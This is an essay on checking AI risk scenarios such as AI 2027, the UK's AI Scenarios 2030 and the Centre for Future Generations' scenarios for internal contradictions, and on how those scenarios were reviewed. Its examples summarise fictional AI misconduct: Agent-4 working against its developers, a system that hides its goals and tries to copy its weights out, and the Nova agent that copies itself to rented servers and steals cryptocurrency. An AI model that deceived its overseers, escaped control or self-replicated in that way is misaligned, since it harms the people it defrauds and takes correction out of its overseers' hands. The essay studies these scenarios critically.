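# Independent review of AI risk scenarios for internal inconsistency

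## What it means for a risk scenario to contradict itself

A risk scenario is a written account of a possible future, with events, dates, actors and often numbers, that people use to think about a danger. Military staffs, energy companies and climate researchers have used such accounts for decades, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too. Reviewing a scenario for internal inconsistency means checking whether its parts can all be true together. The review is independent, at a minimum, when the reviewers did not write the scenario. A reviewer can often find a contradiction without having a view on whether the scenario will happen.

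### A dated story and a set of futures

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), narrates month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that take over more and more of its own research. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. In March Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. By the autumn OpenBrain's safety researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, with humans still in control in the slowdown. Supplements give the forecasts behind the plot, covering timelines, the speed of takeoff and the goals of AI systems.

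The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and its team promised prizes for rival scenarios. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. People have mostly used the scenario to argue in public about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be. Journalists still introduce Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, by mentioning his "viral" scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) does this, and also includes a warning that many of the premises remain hotly contested.

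*AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five contrasting futures and replaces a set from 2023. The office starts from six uncertainties that it judged both important and hard to predict: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It scores each one from 1 to 5 and combines the scores into five futures for 2030. These run from Slow Burn, where progress slackens, through Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy to Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and the leading system conceals its goals. Government departments use the futures to stress-test policies by asking whether a plan would still work in each one. The office doesn't estimate how likely each future is, but it says that each is "internally coherent".

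### Inconsistency and its neighbours

An internal inconsistency is two or more statements that cannot all be true, or that conflict with rules the authors accept. The statements may be in the scenario itself or in the models, appendices, charts and methodology notes that the authors publish with it.

A scenario can also contradict itself by breaking a rule set for it. The Government Office for Science designed its scenarios so that they "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government". But in one of them, Augmented Growth, "allies, including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have set up shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, and setting up safety standards is something governments do. No two events in the scenario conflict, but this one breaks the rule. Perhaps the Office meant to exclude only domestic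 policy, in which case the rule needs rewording and the scenario can stay as it is.

Reviewers can easily mistake other faults, such as factual error, for inconsistency. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace the project's scenario had predicted. The prediction was wrong, but a scenario can overestimate the pace of progress without contradicting itself.

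A scenario can also be improbable without contradicting itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance somewhat under 50%. He disputes their odds but does not accuse them of contradicting themselves.

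Vague statements are hard to contradict, which is their main defect here. In Slow Burn, strategic competition continues "with the lead of the US potentially narrowing", which is compatible with a lead that shrinks, holds or grows. The British authors left out UK policy on purpose. An omission like this creates a contradiction only if some other part of the scenario cannot happen without the missing piece.

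### Where the contradictions turn up

Many contradictions in risk scenarios arise from a word with two meanings. *AI 2027* says that Agent-4, "like all its predecessors", is misaligned, and explains that it has not internalized the company's written rules correctly. A box just below lists Agent-2 as "Mostly aligned". Both statements can be true if "misaligned" means anything short of full success, but they conflict if it means only the systems that people should fear. A reader who wants to know when the danger begins needs to know which meaning is intended. Comparing documents makes the problem worse because, as Mowshowitz complains, different people use "timelines" to refer to different milestones.

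Dates in a scenario can conflict directly, or they can leave too little time for what happens between them. In Slow Burn, progress slows "after 2028", but the outlook at the end refers to "the 2030 slowdown". A charitable reader will take these to be one slowdown, still going on in 2030. The dates in Transformation Economy are harder to judge. AI becomes able to do most remote work only "from 2029 onwards", yet by 2030 it has displaced large proportions of cognitive workers. That gives firms a year or two to buy the systems, reorganise and lay people off. This could happen, but a reviewer would want to see the steps.

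Reviewers can often check quantities for contradictions with simple arithmetic. *AI 2027* says that training GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ floating-point operations and that OpenBrain's new datacentres will allow a training run of 10²⁸, "a thousand times more than GPT-4". The second figure is actually 500 times the first, but the error is harmless because a factor of two doesn't affect the plot. Reviewers worry much more about load-bearing claims, those whose removal would change the outcome or the main lesson.

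Other checks require combining figures from different pages. For 2026, the same scenario puts AI's peak power use at 38 gigawatts worldwide and 33 gigawatts in the United States, which leaves 5 for everyone else. It also gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing capacity, which would take about 4.6 gigawatts, or more if China's older chips are less efficient, as they presumably are. Europe, Japan and the Gulf states would then have to share less than half a gigawatt. Perhaps the US figure includes American-owned datacentres abroad, in which case the figures are consistent.

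Probabilities can also be inconsistent, for instance when the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. A subtler conflict is between a disclaimer and a finding. The Government Office for Science says likelihoods are outside its scope, but one of its key findings is that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". That finding counts against Open Frontier, one of its own five futures, in which many companies and nations compete at the frontier. The Office also tells readers not to take the findings as predictions, but "expected" is hard to read any other way.

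Scenarios are consistent about causes when the same cause has the same effect throughout. In Transformation Economy, unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer demand so much that they cancel almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. Unemployment is even higher in Take-Off, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep growth rapid. The scenarios can describe different events, but the same economic principles should apply in each. Asset owners also take most of the gains in Transformation Economy, so the office needs to explain why their spending does not sustain growth there. Its partial explanation is that profits go overseas, but Britain does not own the leading systems in Take-Off either.

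A conflict of motive arises when an actor does something that its goals give it no reason to do. The leading system in *Take-Off* hides its aims skilfully and already controls critical infrastructure, but a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its own weights to an outside server. *AI 2027* considers the same move for Agent-4 and rejects it with the question "why would it?", since a system that people trust more every month has little to gain by escaping. The attempt in *Take-Off* still makes sense if it came early, before the system had much to lose, but the scenario doesn't specify whether it did.

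A narrative can also conflict with the material around it. In the main text of *AI 2027*, a monitoring agent spots an anomalous transfer and raises the alarm about the theft of Agent-2. In the technical box on the same theft, the attackers have fooled or switched off live monitoring. The two accounts are consistent only if the agent noticed the transfer afterwards or was not part of the monitoring that failed. Scores can conflict with charts in the same way. In the text of *AI Scenarios 2030*, Slow Burn scores 4 for security and 1 for labour displacement, but the written description of its chart puts security at around 5 and displacement "just above 0", on a scale that starts at 1. Whoever described the chart may have misjudged the values by eye.

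### Consistent, true and likely

If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, so a scenario that contains both cannot come true as written. Consistency is therefore necessary, but it is not enough. Slow Burn and Take-Off may each be consistent, but they place AI capability in 2030 at opposite ends of the scale, so they cannot both come true. A planner cannot choose between them on consistency alone.

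The likelihood of *AI 2027* fell and then rose, while any contradictions in it stayed the same. In July 2025 its authors moved their median forecast a year and a half later. When they graded the scenario in early 2026, events were again behind it. In November 2026, after the research group METR had estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

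Readers tend to confuse coherence with probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of mostly professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate for the two events together was more than three times as high as for the suspension alone. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

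Scenario writers' work is to supply reasons, so the effect should worry their readers. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of about 35%, even though no single step seems doubtful. Adding a detail to a story can't make that story more likely, but a detailed story can still be more likely than a different, vaguer one. None of this makes detail a mistake. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the real future will probably differ from the group's story in many ways, but the group chose to be concrete anyway. That choice helps reviewers because every added date or number, while lowering the odds of the whole story, gives them one more thing to check.

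### False alarms

Some apparent contradictions disappear once the reviewer checks who is speaking, because characters can disagree without the scenario contradicting itself. In *AI 2027*, worried researchers at OpenBrain argue that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. The narrator states outright that Agent-4 is misaligned. The scenario would contradict itself here only if the narrator also said that Agent-4 was not misaligned.

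The two endings are alternatives, so a reviewer checks each one against the shared opening but not against the other ending.

Two ranges conflict only if they don't overlap. In late 2025 of the story, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. The Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, which fits. By October 2027 it is two months behind, which is outside the range but not a contradiction, because China has stolen Agent-2 by then. Similarly, OpenBrain's security rating rises between early and mid-2026 because the company has improved its security. Some ranges barely overlap. In Take-Off, the US government keeps new systems to itself at first, shares them with the Five Eyes "several months later" and releases them to the public "several months after that". Take-Off also puts the public around six months behind the frontier, which matches the two delays if each "several"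 means three.

The false alarm that has caused the most confusion comes from mistaking the mode for the median. *AI 2027* depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027, yet its authors' median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's had moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The authors had built the plot around their mode, the single most likely year, whereas the median is the year by which the probability reaches one half. A forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2029. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of *AI 2027* to explain this.

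### Why authors overlook what outsiders notice

Authors can miss a contradiction because they know what they meant. Someone who remembers deciding that progress would slow after 2028 will read "the 2030 slowdown" as that same slowdown and move on. An outsider, who has only the text to go on, is more likely to notice that the dates differ.

The way people write and revise scenarios makes contradictions more likely. The *AI 2027* team wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, and one of them, Scott Alexander, rewrote the material in a livelier style. In December 2025 the team had to replace a chart because its original curve had not come from their timelines model. The Government Office for Science renamed its "Safety" factor "Security", but the explanation of the scores still uses "Safety" once. Each change was sensible, but each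 could leave older text elsewhere that no longer matched. Both teams asked other people to comment before publication, but these errors remained.

Co-authors also tend to share premises, and they may never write down a premise they all accept. An outsider who does not accept it will notice the gap. The same outsider will raise some false alarms by mistaking a character's opinion for the narrator's or a mode for a median. Asking the authors is usually the quickest way to resolve these.

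## How AI scenarios have been reviewed before publication

Most people who write AI scenarios show drafts to outsiders before publication, but fewer explain afterwards who commented, what they asked reviewers to look for and what changed as a result. Five groups have described their process in enough detail to compare. The earliest review was by volunteers at an online workshop in 2021, and the latest was peer review for the British government in 2026. Nearly all the groups asked reviewers whether the story was believable, and reviewers might notice contradictions within it while judging that.

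### Revising until the objections stop

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to collect short, concrete histories of the future. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know whether abstract views about the future, especially predictions of extinction and proposals for avoiding it, could be turned into a plausible story at all. The plan for each story was to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat the last two steps "until realism critiques subside".

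Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, organised a two-day online workshop on this plan in June 2021. Anyone could join, including people who only wanted to criticise others' stories. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), gives two examples of useful criticism. One reader asks whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point. Another asks why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. Both questions are about missing causes, though the first could also expose a contradiction if the writer had earlier described the government as alert and worried. AI Impacts then published a selection of the finished vignettes without the comments that had shaped them.

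When an author ends the review after a round of comments that raises few problems, there is little left to change, so the published text is almost the same as the one the last reviewers read. Larger projects have lost this advantage by editing after their last review.

But a review round can draw few objections for several reasons. Readers may get tired, or those who objected most may not return for the third draft. An author can also end an argument about realism by making the passage vaguer. For example, changing "twenty nations promise" to "many nations cooperate" removes the promise that a reader had wanted explained.

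A story can be realistic at every step and still contradict itself, which is a more basic problem. Suppose that in a vignette, Congress bans large training runs in 2026 and an American company openly finishes one in 2027. A reader could find each event believable and never notice that the two conflict.

AI Impacts also didn't specify how many readers have to run out of objections. If each reader has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular contradiction, three readers working separately will all miss it about 42% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 6% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the real chance that every reader misses it will be higher if they tend to overlook the same things.

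### Publishing the reviews themselves

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* presents an argument rather than a timeline of events. It divides the path to catastrophe into six premises, each with a probability, so a reviewer can disagree with one and accept the rest. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, solicited reviews of the draft "from various sources". The reviewers gave their own probabilities and objections in a survey.

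This is the only one of the five cases in which the public can read the reviews. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) links to the individual reviews, with some of his responses in blue, and to a spreadsheet of everyone's probabilities and main objections. Two reviewers are anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format, so openness has a drawback. Carlsmith added a review by Eli Lifland in 2022 and one by a reviewer named Levinstein in 2023.

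Because the exchange is public, readers can see how misunderstandings were cleared up. Carlsmith at first rejected a claim by Kokotajlo, another of the reviewers, about how someone should spread their probability over different amounts of computing power. After Kokotajlo drew some curves to show what he meant, Carlsmith admitted that he had read the claim "wrongly, and too quickly". He accepted something close to it for a person who started from Kokotajlo's figure, and said he would edit his reply. If the exchange had been private, later readers might have seen only the objection, or nothing at all.

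One reviewer noticed that his probabilities for the separate premises multiplied to 0.4%, although he would have guessed a total closer to a couple of per cent. He wondered whether the long chain of premises had biased him downwards, and Carlsmith shared the worry. Forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who is 99% sure of each of six premises should end up at about 94%, but someone who is uncomfortable going above 90% on any of them will end up at 53%. People judging the fifth premise can also forget that they should be assuming the first four.

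In October 2023 Carlsmith added reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited them with funding from Open Philanthropy. Their survey was very similar to the earlier one but also asked whether the product of their probabilities differed from the number they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction. This is the clearest consistency question in any of the five reviews, although it tests the reviewers' numbers and not the report's own claims.

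The page is less clear about what changed in the report. Carlsmith told Kokotajlo that he had changed two estimates since the version Kokotajlo read. Part of a published review may therefore discuss figures that Carlsmith had already dropped, and readers can learn this only from the comments.

### Many readers and about ten drafts

Far more people reviewed *AI 2027*. Its team credits about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that hundreds of people reviewed the text, and thanks 79 of them by name. One of these is Gary Marcus, who is sceptical that AI will arrive soon. According to one of the authors, Marcus read a draft and liked it. Readers commented in shared documents on roughly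 ten versions.

After publication, the blogger titotal criticised the model behind the scenario's timeline, arguing among other things that its results barely depended on the starting conditions. Another reader asked Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the website, whether the reviews had caught any of this. Habryka, who was not speaking for the authors, replied that he didn't know and would have to look through all the comments on all those versions.

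One of the model's authors answered, from memory, that nobody had raised those criticisms. The team had sent the write-up of the model to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The team had also put only about 5% as much effort into the model as into the scenario. A few people from the forecasting company FutureSearch did review the model, but the team mainly wanted them to estimate its input values and didn't specifically ask about its structure, so they could have done that job perfectly and still missed the flaw.

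The list of 79 reviewers thanked on the website can mislead readers, who will probably assume that the reviewers looked at everything on the site, including the model.

The team's reasons for its decisions are just as hard to recover. When Kokotajlo's median forecast moved back to 2028, the team considered shifting the whole story by about a year. It decided against this because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time without really changing the implications, which seems reasonable. A footnote on the site gave the new median, but Kokotajlo explained the decision in a comment thread, based on what he and Lifland could remember.

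The AI Futures Project continued to seek review of *AI 2027* after publication. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario. The first offer suits contradictions well because anyone who finds one can usually prove it from the text.

A climate scientist suggested a more formal process in which experts, including critics of short timelines, could vouch for a scenario before its release or publish commentary alongside it. One author liked the second idea and said the team might try a version of it. The team's next big scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence, and the team again drew on expert conversations and tabletop exercises.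 In the announcement post, the team promised to respond to comments and critiques after release.

The public discussion under that post is partly useful as a review record but has some obvious defects. One reader complained that the plan did nothing to slow down research into more efficient algorithms. Another called this overstated and pointed to passages about slowing that research, and the first reader later admitted to having mostly skimmed the scenario. The first reader also kept rewriting one comment for half an hour after an author had answered it, so parts of the answer may no longer match the comment.

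The team believes most AI policy proposals would prove unworkable if someone tried to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, adds that a plan is more likely to contain "hidden difficulties or contradictions" if nobody has gamed it out. That is a good reason to write scenarios, but a scenario can expose a plan's contradictions only if the scenario itself is consistent, so somebody has to check that too.

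### An expert group with set questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began inviting experts to review its AI scenarios in the summer of 2024. It sent them a first draft in September and held structured feedback sessions in November. Some people who had been too busy to take part earlier sent comments or joined calls between January and April 2025. CFG looked for experts in academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep commercial interests out. It also wanted reviewers with a range of expertise, including forecasting, US national security and AI governance in China.

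CFG asked every reviewer whether the scenarios were plausible, where the analysis had gaps and whether it represented the key actors well. It also asked specialists about their own fields, so biosecurity experts, for example, commented on AI-assisted biological weapons. This was a sensible use of experts' limited time, but a biosecurity expert may have had little reason to compare the part of a scenario about biological weapons with the part about chip supply.

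The biggest change CFG describes is to its arms-race scenario. The first draft assumed that state-backed competition between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some feedback suggested a long, tense standoff instead, in which countries act more cautiously and avoid direct war. CFG thought both outcomes mattered for policy, so it kept the shared story and wrote two endings. This settles a disagreement about plausibility by including both outcomes, but it would not fix a contradiction in the shared story, which stays the same.

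CFG writes that it grouped the feedback by similarity, "assessed for consistency" and drew up a list of changes. Presumably it was checking whether the comments agreed with one another. If it also checked the finished scenarios for internal consistency, it doesn't describe how.

The published account of the method would have benefited from such a check. CFG refers to a list of 20 experts in Appendix 2, but the list is in Appendix 1 and has 18 names, three of them CFG's own senior fellows. CFG also places the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, after its cutoff date of April 2025, although DeepSeek came out that January. Neither error affects the scenarios, but a third might, because it appears in the reasoning CFG used to choose which futures to keep. There, CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as at least one year, while its table of factors defines it as less than one year.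 The table is almost certainly right, since a lead of several years isn't narrow.

Late editing made review harder. Toward the end of the eight-month project, CFG revised the scenarios to keep up with events and gave its Takeoff scenario an updated ending, in which AI development is spread more widely around the world. CFG acknowledges that some of the late additions received no structured external feedback.

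### A second edition as a second review

The British government's scenarios have been reviewed twice. The first edition was the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for which officials consulted over 70 experts from academia, industry and government through workshops and rounds of peer review. The officials were working towards the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the office acknowledges that experts "developed and reviewed" the scenarios "swiftly" and that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives. The office published the report, dated January 2024, in April 2025.

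The office uses "plausible" to mean that the experts it spoke to generally felt the scenarios could happen, but it doesn't say how many experts had to agree. A research company also asked members of the public how plausible they found each scenario. At an earlier stage, the office tested for coherence by comparing the possible outcomes with each other, and cut 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted for a final five that were diverse and interesting, and the full narratives came after that. CFG worked in the same order. In both cases the documented coherence test covered an outline, so it could not catch contradictions introduced when the full narratives were written.

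When the Government Office for Science updated the scenarios in 2026, peer reviewers found a problem with the outline itself. One factor, adoption, covered both how widely people use AI and how that use affects their jobs. A country where every office uses AI but hardly anyone is laid off could not be scored sensibly on that factor. The office made labour displacement a separate factor, and its new scenario, Augmented Growth, describes roughly that country. Of all the changes in the five cases, this one comes closest to repairing an inconsistency, because "adoption" had meant two different things.

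An annex compares the new scenarios with the old ones and explains why their scores changed. In the first edition's workforce scenario, automation disrupted employment even though AI use scored only 3 out of 5. Its successor, Transformation Economy, raises that score to 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The annex lists changes but not reviewers' comments, so a reader can't tell whether a reviewer asked for this one. It is still the closest thing to a published log of decisions in any of the five cases.

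The log itself contains a mistake. According to the annex, the office raised the access score in Slow Burn from 1 to 2, but the score in the scenario is 3. Perhaps someone raised it again after writing the annex. The narratives had been through expert workshops and peer review by then, but when a score appears in two places, someone has to check both.

### What the reviewers had to look for

| Case | Reviewers and how they were chosen | Main question | Change during review | What the public can see |
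|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2021 | Anyone who joined the workshop | Is it realistic? | Revisions after each round, not itemised | Finished vignettes |
| Carlsmith, 2021–2023 | Reviewers solicited by Open Philanthropy; 21 superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment | How likely is each premise, and what is wrong with the argument? | One correction promised; an extra survey question in 2023 | Most reviews, some replies, a table of probabilities |
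| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Over 100 people, including sceptics | Open comments | Several redrafts, not itemised | 79 names |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 20 experts by its own count, none from industry | Is it plausible, what is missing, who is misrepresented? | Arms race split into two endings | Names, method, a few changes |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 and 2026 | Over 70 experts in 2023; workshops and peer review in 2026 | Is it plausible and coherent? | Labour displacement separated from adoption | Method, score changes with reasons |

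Some reviewers appear in several rows, which is relevant to how independent they were. Kokotajlo and Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report and belonged to CFG's expert group, and Carlsmith reviewed *AI 2027*.

The questions also have a lot in common. A reviewer can judge whether each event is plausible on its own, using what they already know about China, biosecurity or the labour market. To find a contradiction, the reviewer has to remember details from forty pages earlier, and expertise doesn't help much with that. A careful reader with no background in AI could have noticed that CFG defines a narrow lead in two ways.

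Reviewers asked about plausibility will still report contradictions they notice, and some of the more than 100 people who commented on *AI 2027* surely did. The published accounts document only two tests of outlines and one survey question about the reviewers' own arithmetic, but they don't prove that nobody checked the finished texts systematically. The errors that remained are the kind one would expect if nobody was assigned to check the pages against each other.

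### What a usable review record contains

The question put to Habryka is a good test of a review record. Months after publication, an outsider should be able to find out whether any reviewer raised a particular problem and what the authors did about it.

The review record should include every comment, with the passage and draft number it refers to. Without the draft number, readers can't tell whether a comment still applies, as happened when Carlsmith revised his estimates. The record should also list which documents each reviewer read. For *AI 2027*, that list would have shown how few people had looked at the timeline model while there was still time to find more reviewers.

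Each comment then needs a decision, even if the decision is to do nothing, and a reason. The *AI 2027* team had a reason for leaving its story in 2027 and could have recorded it in one sentence at the time. Rejected comments are also worth keeping, because a later reviewer with the same objection can see that the team considered it and can argue with the team's reason instead of starting again.

The last part, re-checking after edits, is the easiest to skip. If a reviewer of Slow Burn says the access score is too low and the authors raise it, the entry should list everywhere else the score appears, such as the chart, its written description and the annex. Someone should then confirm that each has changed. CFG gave several of its scenarios the same opening years, up to the event that separates them, so a late change to that opening has to be checked against every ending that follows from it.

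Keeping such a record takes time, and some reviewers will be less frank if they expect strangers to read their comments. Authors can solve most of these problems by removing names, as Carlsmith did for two reviewers, or by publishing the decisions and reasons while keeping the comments private. When there is no time for another round of review, they can at least mark the passages that nobody outside the team has read. CFG nearly did this when it listed its late additions among its limitations.

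## Turning a narrative into claims that can be checked

To find contradictions between distant pages, a reviewer does the tedious but simple work of breaking the story into separate claims, labeling each one, and comparing the claims that share a label.

The scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) suit this because they are long, full of dates and accompanied by a detailed methodology. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) contains five stories, each with two endings. In one, Diplomacy, an American company called FrontierAI releases an AI agent named Nova to the public. Nova copies itself to rented servers, where the copies run scams and steal cryptocurrency. They collect about $140,000 before the company and US Cyber Command shut them down, and the scare prompts governments to cooperate on AI safety.

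### Making the claim list

The first step is to split the text into numbered claims that could each be true or false on their own, and to note where each one appears. The list should cover summaries, captions and methodology notes as well as the story. Software can draft the list, but a person has to check it.

A sentence often contains several claims, some of them only implied. In Diplomacy, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conditionally approves Nova's release in September 2027. This implies that FrontierAI needed approval, yet around the New Year the company had shared its latest model voluntarily, and officials could only urge it to wait. The passages are consistent if the company had agreed to accept CAISI's decision. A reviewer should mark the need for approval as an implied claim, since the authors may not have meant it.

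Seven entries from a claim list for Diplomacy might look like this:

| No. | Claim | Where | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worrying safety tests lead to a "development pause" | Summary | 2026; pause |
| 2 | FrontierAI discloses Nova's escape | Story | Late 2027; FrontierAI; breach |
| 3 | The US President asks companies to pause further deployments | Story | Late 2027 to early 2028; President; pause |
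| 4 | Work on AI capabilities resumes in the US and China | Story | Mid-2028; requires an earlier stop |
| 5 | EthosAI is the first major company to call publicly for a pause in development | Story | February 2029; EthosAI; pause |
| 6 | The breach was "last year's incident" | Story | Early 2029; breach |
| 7 | A major AI incident slows the growth of training compute | Methodology | 2028; breach |

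The second step is to define each important term, especially "pause." Early in the story, FrontierAI delays one release. After the breach, the President asks companies to stop deploying new systems, and a year later EthosAI proposes to stop developing them as well. The summary places a "development pause" early in the story, but at that point FrontierAI has only delayed a release. In claim 4, work resumes, although nobody in the story has stopped it. Perhaps the companies halted their research when the President asked them to halt deployments.

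This distinction is worth querying because the Unstable Pause ending depends on it. In that ending, the United States and China restrict public releases but let internal research continue, so companies keep improving systems that outside safety researchers cannot examine.

A term can also have two legitimate definitions. When choosing its scenarios, CFG counted AI research as automated once AI agents could speed up the whole process at least threefold. For its charts, it used the score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR. CFG calls the score a proxy, so the two definitions don't contradict each other. Still, a reviewer who records both won't compare a claim about speed with a claim about scores. A reviewer who recorded definitions would also have noticed that CFG's table and its exclusion rules use different meanings of a "narrow" American lead.

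### Tagging and comparing

Next the reviewer tags every claim with its dates, quantities, actors and preconditions (whatever must already be true for the claim to make sense). The reviewer then needs to compare only claims that share a tag. A list of 200 claims contains 19,900 pairs, which is too many to read, but if the tags sort the claims into 20 groups of ten, only 900 pairs remain. Most claims belong to several groups, so the actual reduction is smaller but still large.

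In the table above, the "breach" tag groups claims 2, 6 and 7. The breach becomes public in late 2027, but a narrator writing about early 2029 calls it last year's, and the methodology puts a major incident in 2028. Elsewhere, the methodology dates the breach to late 2027. People loosely say "last year" about something that happened fourteen months ago, and computing growth may not have slowed until 2028. But both discrepancies point to 2028, and the plot works with either date, so the authors may have moved the breach from 2028 to 2027 in a late draft and missed two references to it.

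Tagging claims by actor reveals a different problem. The story includes both the American CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but it seems to use "AISI" for both. In a passage about CAISI's tests, "AISI" urges FrontierAI to delay its release. After the breach, AISI's leaders apologise and senior people resign. These are presumably the Americans, because the British institute soon becomes the basis for a new global one. The American body was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, so some mentions of it were probably updated and others missed.

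Preconditions are easy to overlook because they are usually common knowledge. In Unstable Pause, the head of FrontierAI meets a "newly inaugurated" US President in July 2031, but presidential terms begin in January 2029 and January 2033. Unstable Pause seems to follow that calendar, since another scenario by the same authors has a newly elected president between mid-2028 and mid-2029. A vice-president could have taken over in 2031 after a death or resignation, but it would be remarkable for the story to leave that out, so the simplest repair is to delete "newly inaugurated".

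### Writing up a conflict

A report of a conflict should let the authors judge it without searching their own text. It should include both passages, the rule they break together, the most charitable reading, whether the conflict involves a claim the scenario depends on, and some possible repairs. The most charitable reading is the most sensible interpretation under which both passages are true. If that reading is not strained, the reviewer should ask the authors a question instead of reporting a conflict.

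CFG forecast scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark where 0 is the score of the provided starting solution and 1 is the score of a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| First passage | Scores rise in steps of about 0.05 to 0.1 in scenarios with gradual progress |
| Second passage | In The Plateau, the slowest scenario, agents in 2025 achieve "only modest gains" of about "0.5-1 units at best" |
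| Rule broken | One quantity cannot have two values that differ by a factor of ten |
| Most charitable reading | The second range describes scores, not gains, and 0.75 lies within it |
| Load-bearing? | No. The story needs slow progress, and both passages are meant to describe it |
| Possible repairs | Change the range to 0.05–0.1, or change "gains" to "scores" |

The stated gain is inconsistent with the surrounding numbers. A gain of 0.5 would raise the score to 1.25 in 2025, but CFG gives Take-off, its fastest scenario, only 1.21 for that year. A gain of 1 would take The Plateau past 1.7, the level by which CFG expects the benchmark to stop distinguishing between systems. The most likely explanation is a missing zero.

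For Take-off, CFG describes consistent gains of 0.2 to 0.25 through 2028, but the score rises by 0.46 in the first year, from 0.75 to 1.21. If the steady gains begin only after 2025, three years of them would bring the score to at least 1.81 in 2028, again past the expected ceiling.

When claims conflict, at least one of them must change, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. Sometimes the public record settles this, as when one of the claims concerns a past event. More often the authors have to choose, and their choice may depend on what they wanted readers to learn from the scenario. The reviewer can help by working out what else in the scenario each repair would change. One way is to make the repair on paper and retell the story from that point. If the ending still follows, it didn't depend on the original claim.

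### Finding contradictions in dates

Comparing claims in pairs will miss contradictions that arise only from three or more claims together, which often involve dates. Suppose a scenario says that a company starts training a model no earlier than 1 January, that training lasts at least six months, that the company deploys the model after training ends, and that it does so by 1 May. These four claims can't all be true, although any three of them can.

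*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) describes a general method for such cases. The reviewer rewrites each condition in the form "event B comes at most *w* months after event A" and draws it as an arrow from A to B, labelled *w*. To put a minimum in this form, the reviewer swaps the two events and makes the number negative, so "training ends at least 6 months after it starts" becomes "training starts at most −6 months after it ends".

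| Condition | Arrow | *w* (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts no earlier than 1 January | Start of training → 1 January | 0 |
| Training lasts at least six months | End of training → start of training | −6 |
| Deployment comes after training | Deployment → end of training | 0 |
| Deployment happens by 1 May | 1 January → deployment | 4 |

The arrows form a loop from 1 January to deployment, to the end of training, to the start of training and back to 1 January. The numbers add up to 0 − 6 + 0 + 4 = −2. These conditions therefore require 1 January to come at least two months before itself, which is impossible.

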